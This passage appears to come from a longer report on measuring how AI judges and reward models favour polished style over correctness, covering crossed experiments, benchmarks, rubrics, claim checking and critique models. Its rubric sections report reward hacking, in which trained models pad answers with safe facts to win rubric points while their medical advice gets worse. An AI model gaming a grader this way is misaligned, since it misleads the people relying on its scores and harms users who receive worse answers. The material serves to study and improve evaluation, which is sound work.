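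The two cases are more useful for showing how agents fail, because Kirgis and colleagues could follow every step in the logs. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same problems, so a fault in the first setup is a less likely explanation. The repeat did not add a new research question.

### Whether AI reviewers can tell sound papers from polished ones

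Human peer review is an unreliable standard for AI reviewers to match. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. These figures are consistent because most papers are rejected. If each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they agree on only 125 of those, each also accepts 125 that the other rejects, so they disagree on 250 papers, a quarter of the total.

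A developer can exploit this randomness by submitting many papers and announcing only the successes, much as companies could publish only their best score from Chatbot Arena. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested AI reviewers in two ways. First, they paired well-received and poorly received papers submitted to two AI conferences in 2021 and 2022, judging reception by citations, awards, review scores or a combination. An AI reviewer got a pair right if it made more comments on the poorly received paper. Citations are a delayed test because they accumulate over years, but a fashionable topic or a famous author can also attract them.

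For the second test, they inserted errors into papers from eight fields and counted how many the AI reviewers found. The errors included altered formulas, false claims, faulty reasoning and mistakes in experimental design. OpenAIReview, one of the systems in the table, reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary.

| AI reviewer | Well-received paper identified | Inserted errors found |
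|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview | 83% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with a single prompt | 80% | 31.0% |

DeepSeek was almost as good as GPT-5.5 at identifying well-received papers but found fewer than half as many of the inserted errors. An AI reviewer can evidently predict a paper's reception without being good at finding its mistakes. It may base its prediction on the importance of the topic, the scale of the experiments or the quality of the writing. The papers had also been public for years, so the models may have learned during training which ones became well known.

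The error test is closer to a test of soundness, but it doesn't penalise false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would find every error. GPT-5.5 averaged 19 comments per paper in the first test. When Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points.

The AI reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had a similar problem. They identified many of the faults that the human experts considered decisive, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The other tools rejected every draft, but since both papers were bad, this doesn't show whether those tools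 recognise quality or reject everything.

AI reviewers may also undervalue originality. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI reviews focused too much on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than expert reviews did. This could favour competent papers that add little, which is a different problem from rewarding showy presentation.

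These studies show that the best AI reviewers find many errors and can often predict how researchers will receive a paper. None of the studies gave AI reviewers both a sound but plain paper and a flawed but polished version of it, so they don't show how far good writing can make up for bad science in an AI reviewer's judgment.

### When impressing the audience is the aim

In some open-ended work, some of what would count as showiness elsewhere is part of doing the task well. A campfire ghost story is meant to frighten its listeners, so an atmospheric opening that makes them shiver is part of what makes it good. Similarly, a poster has to catch the eye of people walking past.

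A vote is then a sensible way to measure quality. In AA-3D, a design test from Artificial Analysis, models turn a written brief into an interactive three-dimensional scene. Voters choose between two scenes without knowing which models made them. If the brief asks for something striking, voters are right to choose the more striking scene.

Appeal can still mislead when judges see too little of the work. A detective story may have a gripping first page and a solution that contradicts the clues. Readers who compare only the openings will miss the contradiction, while those who finish the book will feel cheated. Similarly, an interactive scene could look beautiful in its opening view but have controls that don't work. Judges need to read to the end or try the controls to find out whether the work appeals to someone who uses it as intended.

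A concert poster with the wrong date fails its purpose no matter how many people admire it, and so does a stage plan that puts the guitarist on the wrong side. The more attractive of two versions should win only if both get such details right, or if the mistakes are too small to matter to the people who will use it.

The judge's preferences may also differ from the intended audience's, as when a children's story delights literary critics but bores children. In another of Artificial Analysis' tests, Code2Video-AA, models make short product and brand videos from 114 design briefs, and a Gemini model picks the winners. A high score is evidence of a good advertisement only if the Gemini model's choices match the target audience's.

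## How to measure the bias

The three claims about showiness need different tests. An experiment with rewritten answers can show how much a judge's choices depend on style. Testing a leaderboard means comparing its order with the models' true order, and testing selection or training means tracking correctness as the judged score rises. Each test needs at least some answers that someone can check.

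### How much style outweighs a correct answer

To test single judgements, an evaluator collects a correct and a wrong answer to each question and rewrites both in a plain and a showy version, without changing what they claim. Pairing the versions in every combination produces a crossed experiment, in which the correct answer is the showier one as often as the wrong answer is. The judge's choices then go into a logistic regression:

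log-odds that the judge prefers A = a × (C_A − C_B) + b × (Z_A − Z_B)

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Z is showiness in standard deviations. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), so log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. The weight a measures the effect of correctness, and b measures the effect of showiness.

Suppose the weight on correctness is a = 1.5 and the weight on each standard deviation of style is b = 0.6. The exchange rate is then a / b = 2.5, so a wrong answer scores as well as a correct one if its style is 2.5 standard deviations higher.

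| Wrong answer's lead in showiness | Log-odds for the correct answer | Chance that the judge picks it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 82% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.9 | 71% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.3 | 57% |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 0 | 50% |
| 3 standard deviations | −0.3 | 43% |

When both answers come from the same source, the wrong one is rarely showier than the right one by 2.5 standard deviations or more. If the showiness of each answer is independent and normally distributed, this happens in about 4% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. When both answers are right or both are wrong, correctness drops out of the formula, and an answer that is one standard deviation showier wins 65% of the time.

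A low value of *a* can mean that the judge gives little weight to correctness or that it misses errors. Suppose a judge puts a weight of 3 on any error it notices, but notices only half of them. When the two answers match in style, it picks the correct one 95% of the time if it notices the error and 50% if it doesn't, or about 73% overall. The regression would then estimate *a* at about 1, the same as for a judge that notices every error but puts a weight of only 1 on each.

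Asking the judge separately which answer is more correct helps distinguish these cases. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. They fitted a regression like the one above, with a weight for each attribute as the judge perceived it. One Gemma model gave empathy more weight than correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, but on only 64.2% of those about factual accuracy. Some disagreements about the winner may therefore come from different views of the facts, and some from different priorities. The weights don't show whether a judge was right about the facts, so the method still needs an answer key.

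Measuring the bias also requires a measure of showiness that covers tone as well as length and formatting. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) describes a way to score the tone of research abstracts. A language model writes the same content in several voices, such as cautious, technical and visionary, and an AI judge compares the versions to place them on a scale. Comparing a new abstract with these versions then gives it a score.

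### RM-Bench, a crossed experiment for reward models

*RM-Bench*, which tests reward models on short, detailed and formatted answers, is a crossed experiment of this kind. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both the correct and the wrong answers in most categories, so that a reward model could not just favour the better writer. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers to each question and kept one that passed the tests or matched the answer key and one that didn't. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers. Human annotators checked the results, and the researchers dropped most of the 519 chat questions because one of the answers failed the check.

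GPT-4o then removed the formatting from each answer to make the detailed version, and summarised the detailed version to make the short one. Pairing each of the three versions of the correct answer with each of the three versions of the wrong one gives nine pairs per question. The styles match in three pairs, the correct answer has the richer style in another three, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the remaining three.

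The log-odds of accuracy in the matched pairs roughly estimates a, and half the difference in log-odds between the other two groups roughly estimates b. One unit of style is the benchmark's typical gap between a plainer and a richer version, so the exchange rates below are not in standard deviations.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct answer is richer / styles match / the wrong answer is richer | a | b | a / b |
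|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2024 | 89.0% / 74.7% / 46.6% | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3% / 78.0% / 54.8% | 1.27 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9% / 85.7% / 70.1% | 1.79 | 0.79 | 2.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0% / 95.0% / 86.5% | 2.94 | 0.81 | 3.6 |
| Wang's model before the correction | 87.6% / 70.6% / 42.4% | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0.8 |
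| Wang's model after the correction | 73.6% / 69.1% / 56.6% | 0.80 | 0.38 | 2.1 |

For the best model in 2024, a typical advantage in style counted about as much as being correct. The Llama model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* would choose the wrong answer only if that answer's advantage in style were more than three times as large. Its weight on correctness is nearly three times that of the 2024 model, while its weight on style is only about a quarter lower. It therefore seems to resist style mainly because it is much better at recognising correct answers. An experimental version trained on more data reached 93.5% accuracy even when the wrong answer had the richer style.

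Wang and colleagues instead estimated how each training pair affected their model's errors on *RM-Bench*, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points where the wrong answer had the richer style and fell by 14.0 where the correct one did. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%, so the model relied less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers. Evaluators should report all three figures, because the average alone would have hidden the change and the 14.2-point gain alone would have looked like better judgement. The researchers also used *RM-Bench* to choose the training weights, so these results probably overstate how well the method works.

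A crossed experiment can also reveal a bias against rich style. SOLAR-10.7B, one of the models tested in 2024, chose the correct answer 57.5% of the time when that answer had the richer style and 69.4% of the time when the wrong answer did.

Percentages over many questions are an imperfect substitute for the probabilities in the formula. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so 75% accuracy means it gets three-quarters of the pairs right, not that it has a 75% chance on each. The values of a and b are useful for comparing models on the same pairs but may not hold for other questions.

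### JudgeBench, a test of recognising errors

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to keep style out of the comparison. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. From these they made 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, with 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, differences in style should be small. The benchmark therefore tests how well a judge recognises errors, and can't measure how much style would sway it.

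Judges see each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. If they choose a different answer each time, they get no credit. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would choose the correct answer both times in only 25% of pairs, while a judge that chose consistently for reasons unrelated to correctness would score about 50%. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, about twice the coin-tossing score, though Tan and colleagues describe it as no better than guessing. Reward models score each answer separately, so order doesn't affect them and 50% is the right baseline.

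GPT-4o scored 56.6% when the prompt made it answer the question itself first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and o3-mini, a reasoning model added in a later version of the paper, scored 80.9% at its highest setting. o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs, where longer reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

For GPT-4o, recognising a correct answer was about as hard as producing one. It solved 54.6% of the questions and scored 56.6% as a judge. It was better at solving than judging in coding (74% against 60%), but worse in mathematics (59% against 75%).

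The results also depend on which model writes the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. A fair comparison between judges should therefore leave out the model that wrote the answers, or use pairs from several models.

Scores on both benchmarks have since risen considerably. *Skill-RM* (2026) presents a method in which a language model applies a packaged set of evaluation instructions. The method scored 91.5% on *RM-Bench* and 82.1% on *JudgeBench* with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a larger Qwen model, it scored higher on *JudgeBench* (85.2%) but lower on *RM-Bench* (84.2%), so a higher score on one benchmark does not guarantee a higher score on the other.

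Newer benchmarks test judges on longer work. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), AI judges score how well a model uses software tools, and a program provides the reference scores. In one set of tests without a reference answer, the six main judges' agreement with the program fell from 85–87% on easy tasks to 69–73% on hard ones. With a reference answer, agreement on the hard tasks rose to 73–78%. A judge's results on easy tasks may therefore be a poor guide to its reliability on hard ones.

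### Comparing the judged order with the true order

To test a leaderboard, evaluators can rank the models once by accuracy and once by a judge's choices, then count the pairs of models whose order differs. Remeli and Hardt did this on MMLU-Pro and found that the order differed for 6% of pairs, or four of the 66 pairs that 12 models form.

An evaluation should report results for decisive and tied pairs of answers separately, because a judge can reward correctness only in decisive pairs. When Remeli and Hardt ranked models from decisive pairs alone, the share of model pairs in the wrong order fell by about half, from 7.4% to 3.4% on school mathematics and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard.

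Models can be ranked in the wrong order for reasons other than showiness, so the evaluator also has to check whether the model that ranked too high was the showier of the two. If style played no part, that should be true about half the time. Four misordered pairs are far too few to show whether it did, so a convincing test would need many more models, including pairs with similar accuracy but very different styles. It should also include models that developers have tuned to win votes.

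### Following correctness as selection gets stronger

When a judge picks the best of n answers, the evaluator plots two curves against n. One shows the judge's score for the winning answer, and the other shows how often that answer is correct. During training, the number of training steps replaces n. If both curves rise, selection is improving the answers as well as their scores. If the score keeps rising while correctness levels off or falls, the judge is rewarding something other than correctness. A third curve for length or another measure of style can help identify it.

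An evaluator can use one batch of checked answers to plot how often the judge's top choice is correct as the number of answers to choose from grows. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, and the judge ranks a wrong one first, two correct ones next and another wrong one last. One answer picked at random is correct half the time. Of the six possible pairs, the top answer wins three, the second wins two and the third wins one, so the winner is again correct half the time. The top answer is in three of the four possible groups of three, so the winner is correct only 25% of the time. With all four answers, the winner is always wrong, even though the judge's average score for the winner has risen at every step. Averaging these curves over many questions gives the overall result. Unlike the best-of-n formula, this method doesn't assume a bell curve.

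The curves can reveal problems that an ordinary benchmark misses. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored similarly on three tests of judges. When each supplied the reward for training another model, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but under RRM-32B the trained model's average performance in general tasks, science, code and following instructions collapsed. This is only one pair of judges, but it shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to how well a model will perform after being trained on that judge's rewards.

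When people are the judges, the evaluator should also track the false positive rate, as Wen and colleagues did, because an accuracy curve alone would not show whether the remaining mistakes had become more convincing.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Small biases take many comparisons to detect. Suppose a judge prefers the showier of two equally correct answers 55% of the time, and an evaluator wants to distinguish this from 50%. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no preference, counting errors in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. The second figure is the test's power. The number of pairs needed is

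n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50))²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.418 = 1.398. Dividing by 0.05 gives about 28, and squaring that gives about 780 pairs. Halving a small difference roughly quadruples the number:

| True preference | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
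| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

*JudgeBench* has 350 pairs, enough to reliably detect a departure from 50% only if the true figure is about 57.5% or more. Its coding category has 42 pairs, so chance alone could move a score of 50% by 15 points either way.

Comparing two conditions takes more data than comparing one condition with a fixed 50%. An evaluator needs about 1,560 pairs in each condition to tell a 55% preference in one from a 50% preference in the other. Using the same questions in both conditions usually reduces this number, because differences in question difficulty cancel out.

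These figures assume that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if several come from the same question. A judge who doesn't know the answer may get all nine of the question's pairs in *RM-Bench* wrong. If each question supplies m pairs whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With nine pairs per question and a correlation of 0.3, an evaluator would need 3.4 times as many pairs, or about 2,650 pairs from 295 questions instead of 780 pairs from 780 questions. Asking the same judge about the same pair a hundred times would make the estimate for that pair more precise but add no evidence about other questions.

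Missing verdicts can also distort a result if they are more common for some questions. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tests AI judges on code from successive versions of coding agents. The first 15 failed requests to one judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, involved only nine programming problems. Another judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 cases. The researchers based their main analysis on the other three judges' verdicts on a common set of cases, and reported Claude's verdicts separately.

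### What can make the measurement wrong

The most obvious threat is that a rewrite could change an answer's content. *RM-Bench*'s short chat answers are summaries that leave out most of the detail in the longer ones, and a summary of a wrong answer might also leave out the error. Liu and colleagues describe human checks on the original answers but none on the summaries.

A rewrite can also fail to change the style. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), a language model rewrote users' requests in the styles of invented people. According to an AI judge, 96.6% of the rewrites kept the original intent, but only 67.1% took on the new style. If a third of the showy versions in a crossed experiment were no showier than the plain ones, the measured effect of style would be about a third too small. Evaluators therefore need to check every rewrite, or a large sample, for both content and style. *Fairness or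 Fluency?* (2026) includes a checklist for a similar task, in which GPT-4.1 rewrites two different answers in one model's style. The checklist covers, for example, whether the rewrite has kept details such as bold type and whether it has invented any phrasing.

When the rewriting works, it can also show that style is not to blame for a judge's errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes 72 students' mathematics answers that an AI judge had graded very inaccurately. When the answers were rewritten in a standard format that kept the students' reasoning, the judge still graded 88.9% of them very inaccurately, so its main difficulty was evidently with the reasoning. Some improvement was likely even if style had no effect, because the researchers had picked the judge's worst mistakes.

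A wrong answer key makes a good judge look worse. If a judge is right on 90% of decisive pairs but the key has 5% of them the wrong way round, the judge's measured accuracy is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%

This lowers a from 2.2 to 1.8. Errors do more damage if they are related to style. While building *JudgeBench*, Tan and colleagues found that their automatic checks had marked some correct solutions wrong because of minor formatting differences. They had GPT-4o mini check the solutions as well, and dropped any answer on which the two methods disagreed. Formatting can also reveal which answer is correct. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) cites a finding that in the mathematics questions of RewardBench, a popular benchmark for reward models, the preferred solutions often put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "Answer". A reward model could score well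 on these questions by recognizing the format, without doing any mathematics.

Style can also be a sign of competence. Suppose the more polished answer is correct in 60% of decisive pairs in ordinary use. A judge who can't tell which answer is correct would then be right to favour the polished one, giving that difference in polish a weight of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. A crossed experiment removes the connection between polish and correctness, so this sensible habit shows up as bias. Style control on ordinary votes has a related problem, since some of what it removes as style can be real quality. Evaluators can address both problems by testing a judge on natural answers as well as rewritten ones. A judge that does well only on the natural ones is relying on a connection that developers could break by training a weaker model to write well.

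Using only part of a benchmark that crosses style with correctness can make the two correlated again. Cao and colleagues found that the correct answers in their selection of *RM-Bench* pairs were highly predictable from the judges' attribute ratings, because of clear differences in style. Style alone could not predict the correct answers if all nine style pairings were equally common, so any sample should keep them equally common.

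All these methods rely on questions with known answers, and a judge that ignores polish when grading school mathematics may not ignore it when grading a market analysis. To measure the bias in open-ended work, an evaluator has to create some ground truth.

### Planting errors in open-ended work

One way to measure the bias is to plant errors. An expert copies a sound report and adds one important mistake to the copy, such as a wrong unit or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the figures. A writer then produces a plain and a polished version of each. Nobody needs to know how good the report is overall, because the copy with the mistake is worse than the same report without it.

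Suppose a judge prefers the sound version to the flawed one 80% of the time when both are equally polished, but only 55% of the time when the sound version is plain and the flawed one is polished. The error lowers the flawed version's log-odds of being preferred by 1.39, and the polish raises them by 1.19, offsetting most of the penalty. Repeating the test with trivial, serious and dangerous errors would show whether the judge's penalty grows with the harm. A judge may detect errors well and still be a poor guide if it penalises a wrong date as heavily as a wrong drug dose.

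The test also needs unaltered reports, so that, unlike in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge gains nothing by objecting to everything.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones a reviewer has missed. If a reviewer finds 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60%, and reports 30 real errors that an expert confirms, the documents probably contained about 30 / 0.6 = 50 real errors, of which the reviewer missed about 20. This assumes the real errors were as easy to find as the planted ones. They may well be harder to find, since a mistake the author overlooked can fit the surrounding argument better than one added afterwards. Evaluators could reduce this problem by planting mistakes that experts have found in similar work.

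### Grading the work again later

Planted errors cover only the faults that someone thought to plant. To find others, one group of experts can grade the work under the usual conditions, and a second group can grade the same work with more time, better tools or knowledge of the outcome. The second group should not know the first scores or which model did the work. It should also check the winning submissions, because polish may have hidden their errors.

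If the evaluation rewards showiness, showy work should lose more in the second grading than plain work with the same first score. The first scores need to be equal because any group chosen for high scores will tend to score lower when regraded, if luck contributed to the first scores. Suppose plain and showy reports both average 8 out of 10 at first, and a year later the plain ones average 7 and the showy ones 5.5. If the groups were otherwise similar, the extra 1.5-point drop estimates how much showiness inflated the first scores. The study of research ideas by Si and colleagues used a similar method, but compared human ideas with AI ideas rather than plain ones with showy ones.

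If re-grading everything is too expensive, experts can grade a sample and use it to check an AI judge. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares AI judges with the majority view of legal experts on whether research met each item in a list of requirements. It corrects for agreement by chance with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-5.4 had a κ of 0.715 with the experts. It passed 66.3% of items and they passed 67.7%, so they would agree on about 56% of items by chance. Its κ corresponds to agreement on about 87%.

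Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts slightly more often, at 0.726, but the researchers chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were more balanced. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 1.3 items for each one it wrongly passed, whereas Gemini and Claude wrongly failed more than three. The benchmark counts an answer as successful only if it passes every item, so small errors in one direction add up. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the items an answer meets, and its errors are independent, it will fail an answer that meets all ten items about 26% of the time. A judge that was too lenient would pass answers with a missing or faulty part.

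A judge's agreement with experts is only as reliable a measure as the experts' first reading. If a polished memo misled most of them, a judge that made the same error would get full credit, and only a later, more thorough grading could reveal the mistake.

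## Evaluation designs that make correctness count

A judge who gives one overall score can let a clear layout make up for a wrong fact. Evaluators can make that harder by changing the judge's task and resources. They can also train models to write answers that are easier to check.

### Separate scores for correctness and presentation

The easiest change is to have judges score correctness and presentation separately. Judges then have to separate the two as they score, whereas style control estimates the effect of presentation after people have voted.

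Scoring each quality separately can reveal a loss that a single score would hide. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had AI judges rate a medical model's answers on five seven-point scales before and after training. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

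But asking a judge to score correctness separately doesn't make it better at finding errors. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a small test of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. People and GPT-5.4 scored its answers from 0 to 2 on correctness and on groundedness, meaning whether the documents it had retrieved supported the answer. GPT-5.4's average score was close to the human average for groundedness (1.67 versus 1.63) but higher for correctness (1.44 versus 1.24). Agreement on individual answers, corrected for chance, was 0.40 for groundedness and only 0.14 for correctness. GPT-5.4 could see the retrieved documents, which probably made groundedness easier to judge.

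The correctness and presentation scores can also influence each other, as they seem to have done for Hosking's crowdworkers. Using a different judge for each score should reduce this, as should removing the formatting before the correctness judge reads the answer. But averaging the two scores brings back the original problem, because good presentation can again offset an error. It is safer to use presentation only to choose between answers that are correct enough.

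### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric replaces the question "How good is this answer?" with a list of specific requirements. The judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the score is usually the points earned divided by the points available:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here w is an item's weight, and s is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if not. Some rubrics also subtract points for faults.

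The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. According to the survey, models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower and they still handled emergencies unreliably.

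Writing criteria takes a lot of expert time, but strong AI judges can then apply them fairly well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three leading models, which agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. GPT-5 matched the majority on 92.6% of medical items and GPT-4o mini on 82.9%. A small Qwen model matched it on only 61.9%, mostly because it gave credit for items the answer didn't meet.

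The judges often accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part requirement. They also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for mentioning the right topic without making the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes testing for such mistakes by deleting the passage that earned a point and checking whether the judge still awards the point, which sometimes happens.

### When models train on the rubric

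The main objection to rubrics is that they become targets. If each item earns points independently, a model can raise its score by listing many safe facts, even if it gets the important decision wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training models on rubric scores. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, the model increasingly earned points it didn't deserve. On medical questions, the share of its newly earned points that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With gpt-oss-120b, a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the stronger judge also kept improving on HealthBench, while the other peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain.

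A better judge solved only part of the problem. The three reference judges preferred the model trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being accurate or leaving something out. As training went on, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench is less lopsided, but 76% of its weight also rewards including content.

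*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage to how rubrics add up points. A reminder to drink fluids can earn as much as the right decision about whether a patient needs emergency care, though the reminder is far easier to produce. In one test, researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

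The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the summed points. They measured coverage with HealthBench's detailed criteria, and appropriateness with separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

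The model trained on summed points answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. Cutting the answers by 42% left their appropriateness unchanged, so length was not the only problem.

The last row shows the researchers' remedy. They grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. Each group also had a failure clause, such as one that gives no credit for the group if the answer delays urgent care. This recovered more than a third of the lost appropriateness, but the model remained well below its original level.

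Grouping rubric items helps only partly. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point items, three of them about urgency, including advice to see a doctor. An answer that omits this advice but meets the other nine items scores 90%. If the urgency items earn points only when all three are met, it scores 70%. The answer loses three times as many points for the omission, but it can still do well without the advice that matters most. A stricter rule would give no credit to an answer without that advice, just as the chess reward gave none to unsound puzzles.

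Rubric training worked better in other fields. In the same study, AI judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's, and usually preferred its dialogue. In science, the two judges disagreed sharply, but accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level questions with an answer key, rose from 41.1% to 44.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for a larger one. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 2.6 points after medical training and the larger model's hardly changed.

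The objection is therefore strongest for tasks where one decision matters more than everything else in the answer. The evidence from the two medical studies is consistent, but AI judges applied the physicians' criteria, and no clinicians rated the trained models' answers.

Other remedies make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) presents a method that hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, and tracks how much higher the training judge's scores are than those of a stronger judge from another model family. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead checks the rubric for defects before training begins. An evaluator who only wants to compare models can keep some criteria secret, which takes little work beyond writing them.

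### Checking an answer claim by claim

Errors in long answers can be easy to miss among many true statements. Claim checking exposes them by having a person or a model split the answer into separate factual claims, look for evidence on each one, and record whether the evidence supports it. The language model that checked Hackenburg's political conversations this way agreed closely with professional fact-checkers.

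Each claim needs its own search, so longer answers take more work to check. Splitting an answer into claims can also change its meaning. For example, a careless split may turn "the drug is safe for adults with healthy kidneys" into "the drug is safe".

A source may support a claim that is still wrong or doesn't answer the question. In the test of the policy chatbot, the human raters gave its answers an average score of 1.63 for groundedness but only 1.24 for correctness. A checker that sees only the cited passage would miss that difference.

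The usual score, the share of claims that are true, is also easy to inflate. Suppose an answer makes five claims and two are false, for a score of 60%. If the writer adds 15 safe but irrelevant facts, 18 of the 20 claims are true and the score is 90%, although both errors remain. Penalties for false claims don't fix this if every true claim earns a point. With a three-point penalty for each false claim, the short answer scores 3 − 6 = −3 and the padded one 18 − 6 = 12.

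Before seeing any submissions, evaluators can list the points a good answer needs. Graders then give no credit for extra facts and deduct marks for false statements anywhere in the answer. This takes more preparation, and the list may omit a useful point nobody expected, so an expert should be able to add one later and regrade every submission.

### Reference answers, tools and time

A judge who doesn't know the answer can compare a submission with a trusted reference answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open AI models acting as judges averaged 72.3% accuracy with a standard prompt and no reference, and 77.7% with a method that used one. Another method that used a reference raised agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. However, someone has to produce the reference, and the judge may mark down a good answer that takes a different approach.

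Grading against a reference answer works best when the answer is short. For factual questions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an AI judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of a small sample. For questions with a single answer, the judge is instructed to mark "maybe X or Y" as incorrect unless both are right. This rule makes grading consistent, but it gives an honest hedge no more credit than a confident mistake.

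AI judges don't always follow the reference answer they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with conflicting ones and found that judges often relied on what they had learned in training instead. This might sometimes be useful when the reference is wrong, but a judge with a mistaken belief could also overrule a correct reference. Evaluators can swap a few references themselves to find out how often their judge overrules them.

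Tools let judges test an answer directly, and extra time lets them use those tools, but judges with both can miss errors. The programmers in Kabir's study could run code but had little time, and they often missed errors. Reviewers hired by OpenAI could run code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes, but still missed many bugs that a language model found.

### Critiques that point judges to errors

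Those reviewers took part in an early test of written critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to quote suspicious parts of an answer and explain what was wrong. The judge then has specific objections to check instead of having to find every problem alone.

One programming task was to write a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check, so the function could open files it was supposed to block. The code is short and looks reasonable, but a reader who knows about the flaw can confirm it in seconds.

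To create training data, workers added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Because the workers knew where the bugs were, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that only sounded expert.

CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, workers preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The bug counts are firmer evidence than the preferences, because a critique can impress workers without being correct. Models also invented more problems than people did. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones than it did.

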